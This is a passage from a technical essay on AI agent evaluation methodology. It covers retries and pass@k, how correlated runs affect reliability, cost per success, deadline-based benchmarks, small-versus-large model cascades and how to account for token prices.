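where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. For example, if 3 of 10 runs succeed, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 92%, whereas putting 0.3 into the formula gives 83%. These estimators work only when *k* is no larger than *n*, so ten runs per task can't give pass@20 without further assumptions.

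### Three agents that score 30%

If an agent has a 30% chance of success on every task, ten independent tries give a pass@10 (at least one success) of 97% and a pass^10 (ten successes) of about 6 in a million. If a checker stops the agent at its first success, the agent uses 3.2 of the ten tries on average.

If the agent instead always solves the same 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its single-run score is still 30%, but retries add nothing. The table also includes an agent between these extremes, whose chance of success varies widely from task to task (a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.7). Each try costs $1, and an agent stops at its first success or after ten tries.

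| | 30% chance at every task | Chance varies by task | Always or never solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run score | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| pass@10 | 97% | 62% | 30% |
| pass^10 | 0.0006% | 7% | 30% |
| Average tries per task | 3.2 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Cost per success | $3.33 | $8.83 | $24.33 |

With a single try per task, all three agents cost $3.33 per success. Retrying more than triples the first agent's score without changing its cost per success. It multiplies the third agent's cost per success by seven, because that agent spends $10 on every task it will never solve.

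The correlation between two runs at the same task measures where an agent lies between the extremes:

*ρ* = variance of *p* across tasks / [*s*(1 − *s*)]

where *s* is the single-run score. It is 0 for the first agent, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the third. The runs don't need to influence each other for this correlation to arise. One success simply suggests that the task is one the agent finds easy.

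Correlation also limits what a tester learns from repetition. With *ρ* = 0.5, twenty runs of each of 100 tasks measure the average score about as precisely as single runs of 190 different tasks. A tester who wants a precise average should therefore add tasks before adding runs, if suitable tasks exist.

### Real agents

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) introduced Thinkingbox-Bench, a benchmark that makes these differences visible. It has 507 workplace tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or extending an insurance payment. A language model plays the customer or employee, and a run passes only if it leaves the company's database in exactly the right state. Thirty tasks also have requirements for the final message. The team ran each of 18 language models 20 times on every task.

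GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same single-run score, 58.3% and 57.4%. But Astra solved 231 tasks in all 20 runs and 147 in none, while Kimi-K3 solved only 68 in all 20 and failed only 31 in every run. Their pass@20 scores were therefore 71% and 94%. If every task had been equally hard for Astra, it would have solved nearly all of them at least once and almost none in all 20 runs.

METR's software tests show a similar pattern. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In 83% of the pairings of a system with a task, the system's runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60% if runs were independent, with a success rate that depended only on the system and on how long the task takes a person.

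Two tasks that both take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. The 60% prediction ignores this, so the gap isn't evidence that one run affects another. Nguyen and Fithian therefore also fitted an item response model that gives each task its own difficulty. It includes a separate correlation for runs by the same system at the same task, since a system may be unusually good or bad at a particular task for its overall ability. The model gives less weight to extra runs at one task because they partly duplicate the information from earlier runs.

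### What repeated runs can identify

Two runs per task are enough to tell the three invented agents apart. The first succeeds on both runs for 9% of tasks, the second for 19.5% and the third for 30%. With *n* runs per task, a tester can estimate the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*n*, but not the full distribution of *p*.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) asked whether repeated runs can also show how failures arise during a task. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Some analysts inferred from the shape of this decline that an agent's risk of failure, per minute of human work, falls as the agent gets further into a task. Zhao proved that single-run results can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce a decline of the same shape.

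Repeated runs add the missing information if certain assumptions hold. In Zhao's model, with some letters changed, the chance of success at a task is

*p* = exp[−*Z*(*t*/*t*₀)^*q*]

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *t*₀ sets the scale and *Z* is the task's difficulty for the agent. The risk of failure rises during a task if *q* is above 1, stays constant if it is 1 and falls if it is below 1. The chance of two successes is *p*², which doubles the quantity in the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/*q*) times as long also doubles it. If the risk is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task should therefore equal the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. If *q* is 2, the longer task would take about 85 minutes instead of two hours. A tester can estimate *q* by comparing the curve for two successes with the curve for one.

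To read *q* as a risk within a task, the tester must assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao proved that results recorded only at the end of runs can't show whether this assumption holds if they fit some model in which it does. More runs or a better statistical method would not help.

The assumption failed in Zhao's own experiments, in which language models worked through chains of arithmetic. In a pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A later experiment suggested that most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. These were not agent tasks, for which the effect may differ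 in size. Benchmark designers could check for it by writing short and long versions of some tasks with the same beginning, and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

Zhao also had to assume that runs at the same task are independent once its difficulty is known. This might not hold if, for example, runs launched together share a server fault. In METR's data, pairs of runs from the same batch did not clearly agree more than pairs from different batches. But the test was weak, detecting an extra correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time in simulations.

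When an agent's runs all give the same result, the reason matters to a buyer. An agent that fails repeatedly because it finds the task hard will probably fail the buyer's retries too. If a fault on the day of the test caused the failures, a retry on another day might work.

### When retries count as competence

A programmer whose tests reliably catch errors can let an agent retry until the tests pass. Pass@k is then a fair measure of what the agent can do, provided that the price includes the failed runs. Someone who can't check the answers can expect only the single-run success rate, however high pass@k is.

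The office tasks in Thinkingbox are closer to the second case. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs across 12 models and found that 85% had ended cleanly, with a final message and no open question. In 81%, the agent had also changed the company's records, and in 67%, its last tool call had also shown no explicit error. A manager who looked only for these signs of trouble would have accepted most of the failures. The benchmark also resets the database before every try, whereas a real company that retries a failed refund may first have to reverse the wrong one, so it could not expect to reach Kimi-K3's 94% success rate.

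An imperfect checker can make retries harmful. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the agent stops at the first accepted answer or after ten tries. If the agent has a 30% chance at every task, 81% of its accepted answers are right. If it instead always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, ten tries are enough to get a wrong answer accepted on 65% of the impossible tasks. Only 40% of its accepted answers are then right, compared with 81% if it had tried each task once. Testers should therefore report wrong acceptances as well as pass@k.

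The cost of checking answers can also change which agent is cheaper. Suppose one agent costs ten cents per run and succeeds 30% of the time, while another costs a dollar and succeeds 60% of the time. Without checking costs, the first costs 33 cents per success and the second $1.67. If a person must spend $5 of working time checking each answer, the figures become $17 and $10, making the more reliable agent cheaper. Reliability is worth even more when a wrong answer does further damage. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% can be far more valuable than going from 40% to 45%.

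### Many samples, with and without a checker

Researchers used retries on a very large scale before agents became common. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a competition programming system whose accuracy rose from near zero with one try to over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if one of the system's ten best answers was correct. METR's note quotes *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Bradley Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample often rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples.

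Differences between tasks can explain this pattern. Imagine a benchmark divided equally among tasks that a model solves 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time on a single try. With ten tries per task, the model would solve about 19% of the benchmark. It would solve 43% with 100 tries, 68% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds about 24 points, mostly because the model starts to solve the next hardest group of tasks. The curve looks like steady improvement, although the model's chance of solving each task on a single try never changes.

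Without a checker, someone has to choose among the answers. The simplest method is majority voting, which takes the most common answer. It helps when the right answer is the most likely one. With eleven votes on a yes-or-no question, voting raises a 60% chance of being right to 75%, but lowers a 30% chance to 8%. When wrong answers are scattered among many possibilities, a 30% chance may be enough for the right answer to win. Voting doesn't help an agent that always gives the same answer.

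Another method is to have a reward model, a model trained to grade answers, pick the best one. Brown and colleagues found that in areas without automatic checkers, the gains from both voting and reward models levelled off after several hundred samples. More samples made it more likely that at least one was correct, but these methods couldn't reliably identify it.

Combining runs this way is harder when agents act. Two agents may repair the same program in different ways and both be right, so counting identical answers can miss their agreement. If a task changes records, each run would also need its own copy of the database, and only the chosen result would be applied to the real one.

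### The HumanEval comparison

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues used retries to test whether elaborate agents were better than simple ones. They ran the agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, using a version with example tests for every problem. Agents could run these tests, but separate tests determined their scores.

Their three simple baselines all stopped once an answer passed the example tests:

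- Retry asked GPT-4 the same question up to five times, with the randomness setting, called temperature, at zero.
- Warming did the same but raised the temperature to 0.3 and then 0.5 on later tries.
- Escalation began with a cheap model and moved up through three more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4.

They compared these with LDB, which debugs a program step by step; Reflexion, which has the model comment on its mistakes before trying again; and LATS, which searches through alternative solutions. The costs are for all 164 problems, averaged over five rounds.

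| Agent | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best elaborate agent at less than half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. The pattern was similar with older versions of the models. In escalation, the example tests were an imperfect check, since some of the cheap models' programs passed them but failed the final tests. Escalation still came within five points of GPT-4 alone for about a seventh of the price.

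The comparison showed that anyone testing a new scaffold should compare it with plain retries at the same cost before crediting it with a higher score. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and debugging help on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench.

HumanEval has since become too easy to settle the question. Li and colleagues tested eight recent models on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems with more tests. All eight scored between 91% and 95% in single runs with no way to execute their code. Giving them a Python interpreter and asking them to test their answers changed their scores by less than two points. GPT-5.4 solved 97% of the problems at least once in five runs and 88% in all five, so retries can add little.

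Buchanan and colleagues found that extra time on Terminal-Bench removed most of one scaffold's lead over another. This gives some support to the 2024 warning, but they did not compare either scaffold with simple retries at equal cost.

### The price of success and the price of reliability

Li and colleagues also calculated what each model's 10,140 Thinkingbox runs cost. They divided this total by the number of successful runs and, separately, by the number of tasks the model solved all 20 times. The table shows seven of the 18 models.

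| Model | Single-run score | Tasks solved all 20 times | Cost per success | Cost per task solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 16 | $0.142 | $33.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | $0.177 | $24.36 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
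| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | $0.475 | $13.30 |

GPT-5.6-sol has the lowest cost per success but ranks third by cost per task solved every time. GPT-6 Astra rises from eighth on the first measure to second on the other. Kimi-K2.6 costs just 14 cents per success, but it solved only 16 tasks every time.

The last column includes the cost of all 20 runs at all 507 tasks, so it is not the price of a reliable result. More runs would raise the total cost but could not increase the number of tasks with a perfect record. Dividing by 20 is more useful because it gives the cost of attempting the whole benchmark once, per reliably solved task. That is about 34 cents with GPT-5.4, 37 cents with Astra and 49 cents with GPT-5.6-sol. Passing all 20 runs does not prove that a model is reliable at a task, since a model with an 86% chance of passing each run has about a 5% chance of passing all 20.

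The right ranking for a buyer depends on what they can check and predict. GPT-5.6-sol suits a buyer who can recognise success and safely undo a failure, while Astra suits one who can find out in advance which tasks it handles reliably and send it only those. For a buyer who can do neither, the single-run score is a better guide than either ranking, and every model in the table fails at least a third of the time.

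### Cost-of-pass

Cost per success for a whole benchmark can hide the tasks on which retrying is hopeless. The cost-of-pass framework, which METR describes from a 2025 paper by Erol and colleagues, instead calculates a price for each problem:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / chance of success on that problem

Suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt and has a 90% chance of solving one problem and a 2% chance of solving another. Its cost-of-pass is $1.11 for the first and $50 for the second. If it attempts both problems equally often, the pooled cost per success is only $2.17, because nearly all the successes come from the easy problem.

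Erol and colleagues then choose the cheapest option for each problem, which may be another model or a human expert. If an expert charges $20 for either problem, the agent should take the first and the expert the second, for an average of $10.56 per problem. An agent that never solves a problem has an infinite cost-of-pass on it, so that problem should go to another model or an expert.

The formula equals the expected cost of a correct answer only if retries on the same problem are independent. It gives each problem its own success rate, so it accounts for differences in difficulty, but it doesn't account for one failure making the next more likely. An agent that keeps notes from a failed attempt and follows the same wrong plan again would cost more than the formula predicts, while one that learns from its mistakes would cost less.

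The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer for free. Success rates are also hard to measure where they matter most. If an agent fails 20 times out of 20, its estimated cost-of-pass is infinite, but its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, which at $1 per attempt would make the cost-of-pass about $7.

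## Tests with deadlines and the case of fast small models

A user can retry a failed task only if a late answer is still useful. If call-centre software has to stop recording while a customer reads out a card number, stopping ten seconds late is useless. Most benchmarks don't reward speed beyond finishing before the timeout, so they miss the main advantage of a fast model. Statistical correction doesn't reliably fix this. LaRT, for example, lowers a fast model's ability estimate when slower models tend to be better. A more direct solution is to make the timing of the answer part of the task.

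### Decisions that go out of date

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tested models that make repeated decisions while events unfold. Its eight invented scenarios include two each about debugging a program, assembling a product, handling a support call and controlling a presentation by voice. Each scenario is a series of 60 snapshots, each containing the rules and the evidence so far. The model answers six or seven multiple-choice questions about every snapshot. Software combines the relevant answers into one decision and applies it until a newer one arrives.

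In one support call, the rules require the agent to return to a customer who has been on hold for four steps. Suppose the snapshots come every 2 seconds and the model takes 2.4 seconds to answer. When the fourth step arrives, the software is still applying "wait", which was correct for an earlier snapshot but no longer is. Even if the model never makes a mistake, the software will keep applying "wait" for another 2.4 seconds.

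Lin and Wang therefore measure in-force accuracy, the share of time during which the decision being applied is correct. Untimed accuracy ignores when answers arrive. They recorded every model with snapshots 2 seconds apart, then recalculated the results for intervals from 0.5 to 8 seconds, keeping the same answers and delays. This assumes that a server would respond just as quickly to more frequent requests. The overall score is

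score = (1 / ln 16) ∫ *A*(Δ) *d*Δ/Δ, for Δ from 0.5 to 8 seconds

where *A*(Δ) is in-force accuracy with snapshots Δ seconds apart. The logarithmic weighting gives each doubling of the interval a quarter of the score. In an ordinary average, intervals of 4 to 8 seconds would have more than half of the weight, and those below 1 second only 7%.

The table compares three OpenAI models with Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions. "Low" and "none" are settings for how much a model reasons.

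| Model and reasoning | Median response | Untimed accuracy | Score if every answer were right | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 93.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 1.36 s | 81.9% | 65.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 53.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2.44 s | 89.9% | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 1.31 s | 43.5% | 66.6% | 30.9% |

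Jev beat all three models at low effort by 6 to 13 points, although its untimed accuracy was 27 to 38 points lower. But speed didn't always make up for worse answers. Turning off Luna's reasoning saved 1.13 seconds but lowered its untimed accuracy by 46 points, and its score fell by about 15 points. Turning off Terra's reasoning saved 0.77 seconds and lowered its untimed accuracy by only 14 points, and its score rose.

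### Splitting the losses

Lin and Wang classify every moment when the decision in force is wrong. It is a judgment error if the situation hasn't changed since the snapshot but the model answered wrongly. It is a stale error if the answer was right for its snapshot and the correct decision has since changed. Some errors are both wrong and out of date, and the time before the first answer counts as lateness. The result is an exact equation:

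*A* = *O* × *U* + *λ*

*O* is the share of time when the decision in force comes from a snapshot whose correct decision still applies. It is also the accuracy a model with perfect judgment would achieve with the same delays. *U* is the model's accuracy during that time, and *λ* is the small share of time when an answer that was wrong for an outdated snapshot happens to be right for the new situation.

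The correct decision changes about 22 times per scenario, creating about 23 periods. With snapshots 2 seconds apart, a scenario lasts 120 seconds, and a model loses roughly its response time at the start of each period. Jev loses about 5 seconds in total, or 4%, while Terra without reasoning loses about 31 seconds, or 26%. Multiplying each model's remaining share of time by its untimed accuracy gives predicted in-force accuracies of 60% for Jev and 61% for Terra, compared with measured accuracies of 59.5% and 61.3%.

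This separates speed from competence more directly than a joint speed-accuracy model does, because it doesn't assume how the two are related across a population. Astra lost almost all of its points to lateness and was stale for 47% of the weighted time. Jev was stale for less than 4% of the weighted time but had judgment errors for 35%. A faster server would therefore help Astra a great deal but Jev very little.

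Jev's lead is less secure than the split, because that lead comes from the shortest intervals. With snapshots 8 seconds apart, Astra's decisions were right 87.5% of the time and Jev's 61.6%. Astra and both versions of Terra overtake Jev if the score uses ordinary rather than logarithmic weights, or leaves out intervals below 1 second. Jev also scored 39% on the debugging scenarios, while most of the OpenAI settings scored about 50%. A buyer should therefore look at the results for the interval that matches their application.

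The delays also include time spent on the network and the provider's servers, the problem that Jo and Wilson raised about response times. When Lin and Wang subtracted an estimate of the part of the delay that didn't depend on the number of tokens, Terra at low effort overtook Jev at the 2-second interval. They can't tell how much of that part came from the network, so "lateness" here depends on the service and the place it was used from, as well as the model.

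Jev's result doesn't show that small models in general are underrated. On Lin and Wang's own hardware, the 27-billion-parameter Kev-27B scored 62.2%, more than any model in the table. But the much smaller Kev-4B answered only 22% of snapshots correctly even without time pressure. When Terra corrected Kev-4B's answers, the pair scored 43.8%, less than Terra alone, because Kev-4B's quick wrong answers replaced earlier decisions that were still right.

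The best result, 69.5%, came from combining a fast model, Perplexity Decider, with slower corrections from Astra. Lin and Wang calculated that score from separate recordings, so running both at once might be slower.

### Thinking modes and eye charts

Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, used eye charts for people who can't read letters to test models that accept images. Each main chart shows 61 copies of the letter E, and the model must report which way each one faces. The team used the ordinary chat apps in "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, without a deadline, and collected 50,420 judgments of individual letters.

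| Model | Fast: correct | Fast: median time | Thinking: correct | Thinking: median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 64.1% | 8 s | 96.6% | 85 s |
| GPT | 97.0% | 70 s | 93.3% | 104 s |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 11 s | 64.4% | 46 s |

Grok took about eleven times as long in Thinking mode, and its result improved from poor to excellent. Thinking mode made GPT slower and slightly less accurate. Among these three models, someone who needed an answer within half a minute would do best with Grok in Fast mode, while someone who could wait two minutes might choose GPT in Fast mode. An accuracy ranking without times would not show that Grok in Fast mode is the best choice for the shorter deadline.

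The timing was crude. Operators used stopwatches and recorded times in different formats, and those times included handling the app as well as waiting for the model. The researchers discarded times under 1 second or over 600 seconds and relied mainly on one operator's records. These problems can't plausibly explain an elevenfold difference, especially as all three operators got 8 or 9 seconds for Grok's Fast mode, but they make GPT's increase from 70 to 104 seconds less certain.

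GPT's drop of 3.7 points is also weaker evidence than one would expect from so many judgments. On charts where every E faced the same way, models usually gave the same answer for the whole chart, so one misreading could produce 61 errors. Wasif and colleagues nevertheless calculated their margins of error as if each letter were an independent test. Grok also improved without longer thinking. In Fast mode, its accuracy rose from 52% to 77% when the prompt included a rule for working out the letter's direction.

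### Slow servers and timeouts

A clock-time limit penalizes an agent for time spent waiting on a server, even when the work isn't urgent. Suppose a task has a 15-minute limit, and an agent needs 40 calls to its model plus 5 minutes to run programs. If each call takes 10 seconds, the agent finishes in under 12 minutes, but if each takes 20 seconds, it fails with the same plan and answers because it would need more than 18 minutes.

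Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found in their Terminal-Bench 2.0 logs that variable server delays, failed requests and retries used up time the agent needed for the task. Running several tasks on one machine also slowed the downloads that nearly every task requires. The team then reran the benchmark without its time and memory limits, with five runs per task in each condition.

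| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 4 or 5 points. GPT-5.2-codex led GPT-5.2 by 6 points with the limits and trailed it by 1 without them, so a tester could conclude that either model is better. Haiku, Anthropic's small and fast model, gained almost nothing without the limits. Its gap to Opus grew from 32 points to 40, so the limits had made the small model look closer to the large one.

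Gupta and colleagues removed the time and memory limits together and did not measure how many failures came from slow servers. *ARE* (2025), a paper on simulated environments for agents, reports lower scores in real-time tests when providers limited the rate of requests, but leaves those results out because nobody could reproduce them. Slow servers can therefore cause failures, but we don't know how many points they typically take off a score.

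Some limits were too tight. Buchanan and colleagues found that contributors to Terminal-Bench had set limits based on their own use, and that even the reference solution could hit the memory or disk limit on some tasks. The revised benchmark gives the reference solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needs. This makes the task feasible, but an agent slower than the reference solution may still run out of time.

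Small models can also time out. With the simple Terminus-2 scaffold, Qwen 3.5 9B and GPT-5.4 mini failed mainly because of timeouts. A model that generates tokens quickly may still finish late if it takes more steps or keeps trying things that don't work.

Testers can separate the model's decisions from its speed by simulating time. *ARE* includes an "instant" mode in which every action takes one simulated second, however long the model needed. The difference between this score and the real-time score shows how much the model's slowness lowers its score. An easier check is to record when each run finished and rescore it under tighter limits. *AlphaDiana* did this with 17 lower limits for 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark. In 35 of them, at least one lower limit preserved 99% of the original accuracy, so the original limit was not critical. Rescoring can't show what a run would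 have achieved with more time.

### Small and large models at equal cost

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that agents should divide work into simple subtasks and give most of them to small models, which developers can train further for each job. If that is right, a ranking by general ability undervalues small models. Later measurements support the argument when tasks are short and easy, but not when they are long or hard.

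*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) with GLM-4.7 (355 billion) on SWE-bench Verified. It grouped the tasks by how long an experienced engineer would need to complete them.

| Human time | Tasks | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 36% | 68% |
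| Over 1 hour | 45 | 2% | 36% |

Each model had one run per task, with a two-hour limit. The small model solved about 1 of the hardest tasks and the large model about 16, so few of those tasks would be worth giving to the small model first.

Zhou and colleagues used these runs to simulate a system that tries the small model first and starts again with the large one if the small one fails. This system used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours (running time multiplied by the number of processors) than the large model alone and solved 73.4% of the tasks, compared with 71.2%. But the average time per task doubled, from about 42 minutes to 84.

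The saving would probably be smaller in real use. The simulated system switches models whenever the small model's program fails the benchmark's own tests, which a real user wouldn't have. It saved the most when the small model could use the full two hours, which suggests that the saving came more from those tests than from the timeout.

In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), switching from a small to a large model on 40 tasks raised the success rate by 17.5 to 26.7 points and cost roughly five times as much per task. At equal token prices, the two would have cost about the same, because the large model used fewer tokens. A user could run the small model about five times for the price of one run with the large model, but the extra runs would close the gap in success rate only if the small model's failures varied from run to run.

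The length of the task can decide which model is cheaper. *When Is Smaller Greener?* treats a task as *L* steps that must all succeed. If a model uses energy *e* per step and gets each step right with probability *r*, a completed task costs *eL* / *r*^*L*, including failed attempts. A small model *a* and a more reliable model *b* cost the same when

*L* = ln(*e*_b / *e*_a) / ln(*r*_b / *r*_a)

If the small model uses a tenth of the energy per attempt and gets 95% of steps right, against 99% for the large one, the two use the same energy per successful task at about 56 steps. The small model uses less for shorter tasks, and the large model uses less for longer ones. The same formula works with time or money in place of energy.

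The paper tested 15 open models on two artificial tasks. In one, the model kept a running total of a customer's order. At 20 steps, a 3-billion-parameter model used about a tenth of the energy of a 27-billion-parameter model per completed task. It would also need about 5 seconds per success, based on the measured step times, compared with 33 for the larger model. At 100 steps, however, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used almost four times as much energy as one with 8 billion.

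The other task required the correct tool call for each change to a customer's account. Only six of the 15 models completed any 50-step version in 15 runs. If the 3-billion-parameter model made errors at a constant rate, it would succeed about once in 38 attempts, using more than five times the energy of the 27-billion-parameter model. This estimate assumes that each retry has an independent chance of success. The tests used 15 different tasks with the randomness setting at zero, so repeating the same task would probably produce much the same mistakes.

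Extra time doesn't always help either. In the longer Terminal-Bench runs by Buchanan and colleagues, the smaller open models levelled off below the stronger ones, even though a task counted as solved if any run succeeded. The remaining gap therefore came from tasks the smaller models couldn't solve at all.

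## What to count as cost

An agent can save one resource while using more of another. When Zhou and colleagues simulated trying a small coding model before a large one, processor time fell by 16% but the average wait doubled. A tester who reports cost next to a score has to choose a unit, and that choice can affect which agent looks efficient.

| Unit | What it measures | What distorts it | A question it suits |
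|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Rereading, hidden reasoning, differences in model size | Does this model do better with a larger budget? |
| Dollars | What the user pays | Price changes, discounts, subsidies | Which agent should I buy today? |
| Seconds | How long the user waits | Server load, network delays, hardware | Will the answer arrive in time? |
| Arithmetic operations | Computation inside the model | Estimation errors, memory needs, idle hardware | Is this model's design more efficient? |
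| Tools and experiments | Resources used outside the model | Missing records | What does the whole job cost? |

### Tokens and their prices

An agent that uses fewer tokens than another can still cost more, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. On a long run, most of what an agent reads is conversation it has already read. Providers cache the processed form of that text and charge much less when the model reads it again. GPT-5's prices, as listed in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, were $1.25 per million tokens of new input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output. The table applies these prices to two invented agents that use the same model.

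| | Agent with a long conversation | Agent with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 1,800,000 | 0 |
| Output tokens | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Total tokens | 2,020,000 | 160,000 |
| Cost if cached input is 10% of the full price | $0.68 | $0.73 |
| Cost if cached input is 20% of the full price | $0.90 | $0.73 |
| Cost with no discount | $2.70 | $0.73 |

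The first agent uses more than twelve times as many tokens but costs slightly less. It is no longer cheaper if cached input is priced at 20% of the full price instead of 10%. A tester could easily use the wrong rate. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* lists the 10% price but uses 20% in its cost formula for GPT-5.

Testers who study past runs may not know the cache price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running many models on three benchmarks by multiplying token counts by the cheapest listed prices. The researchers ignored cached tokens on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because there were few of them. On SWE-bench Verified, where cached tokens made up much of the bill, they applied current cache prices to older runs. This is a reasonable estimate, since they found only one case of a company changing the ordinary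 token prices of an existing proprietary model, but it would miss any past change in the cache discount.

A tester who runs an open model on their own machines isn't billed per token. They can use the price charged by a company that hosts the same model or a similar one, but that price reflects the company's hardware and how busy that hardware is. Suppose a server costs $4 an hour and can generate 2,000 tokens a second. A million tokens cost 56 cents if the server is always busy and $5.56 if it is busy a tenth of the time. The hosting company's price suits a buyer who would rent the model, but it could be far too low for a hospital that has to keep its own server running overnight for a few requests.

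Token counts avoid these pricing problems but are hard to compare between models, because companies divide text into tokens differently and users can't see some of the reasoning. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for language models, predicts that future price lists will bundle visible tokens, hidden reasoning and adjustable computation, which would make prices per million tokens harder to compare.

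### Spending on 500 coding tasks

For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, researchers ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using a scaffold called OpenHands. The average task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. A model's most expensive run at a task typically cost twice as much as its cheapest, but in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. A buyer who budgets from a single run could therefore badly misjudge the cost of the next one.

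Some models consistently used more tokens than others. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked similarly by token use on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, so the difference wasn't simply due to some models attempting harder tasks. On the 100 tasks that every model failed, GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens than on the tasks that all eight solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. The agents seem to have been unable to reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop.

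Human judgments of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. Experts had estimated how long each task would take a developer, and the Kendall correlation between their estimates and the tokens used was 0.32. Ignoring ties, this means that in about two out of three pairs of tasks, the task with the longer estimate took more tokens. About 13 of the 194 tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour.

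AISI's power law linking tokens to human working time is compatible with this, because AISI's tasks ranged from minutes to many hours, while the SWE-bench ratings are broad categories that put nine tenths of the tasks under an hour. Human time can predict that a day-long task needs a larger token budget than a ten-minute one and still be nearly useless for predicting which of two half-hour tasks needs more tokens.

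The agents' own estimates didn't help much either. Each agent inspected the task and predicted its own token use, but the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model's predictions tended to be too low.

### A cause of success or a sign of trouble

More expensive tasks had lower success rates, as one would expect if hard tasks take longer and fail more often. To remove the effect of differences between tasks, the researchers ranked each model's four runs at the same task by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. Agents reopened and re-edited files much more often in the more expensive runs.

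These records can't establish that the extra money was wasted. Suppose an agent's first repair costs $1 and works 60% of the time. The agent runs the tests, and if the repair has failed, it spends another dollar on a second attempt that works half the time. All of its $1 runs succeed and only half of its $2 runs do, because only runs whose first repair failed reach $2. Spending therefore appears to lower accuracy, but a $1 limit would cut the agent's overall success rate from 80% to 60%.

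A tester can also make the opposite error. If an agent writes extra tests and documentation after a successful repair, its successes will cost more than its failures. The tester might then recommend a bigger budget, though the money would only pay for more documentation.

Comparing runs at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, but each run's length still depends on how well that run is going. In a study described below, wrong answers took longer than right ones even for models that answered exam questions without long sequences of actions. A detailed record can show which successes a smaller limit on run length would have cut off, but not which successes a larger limit would add.

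### Prices that keep moving

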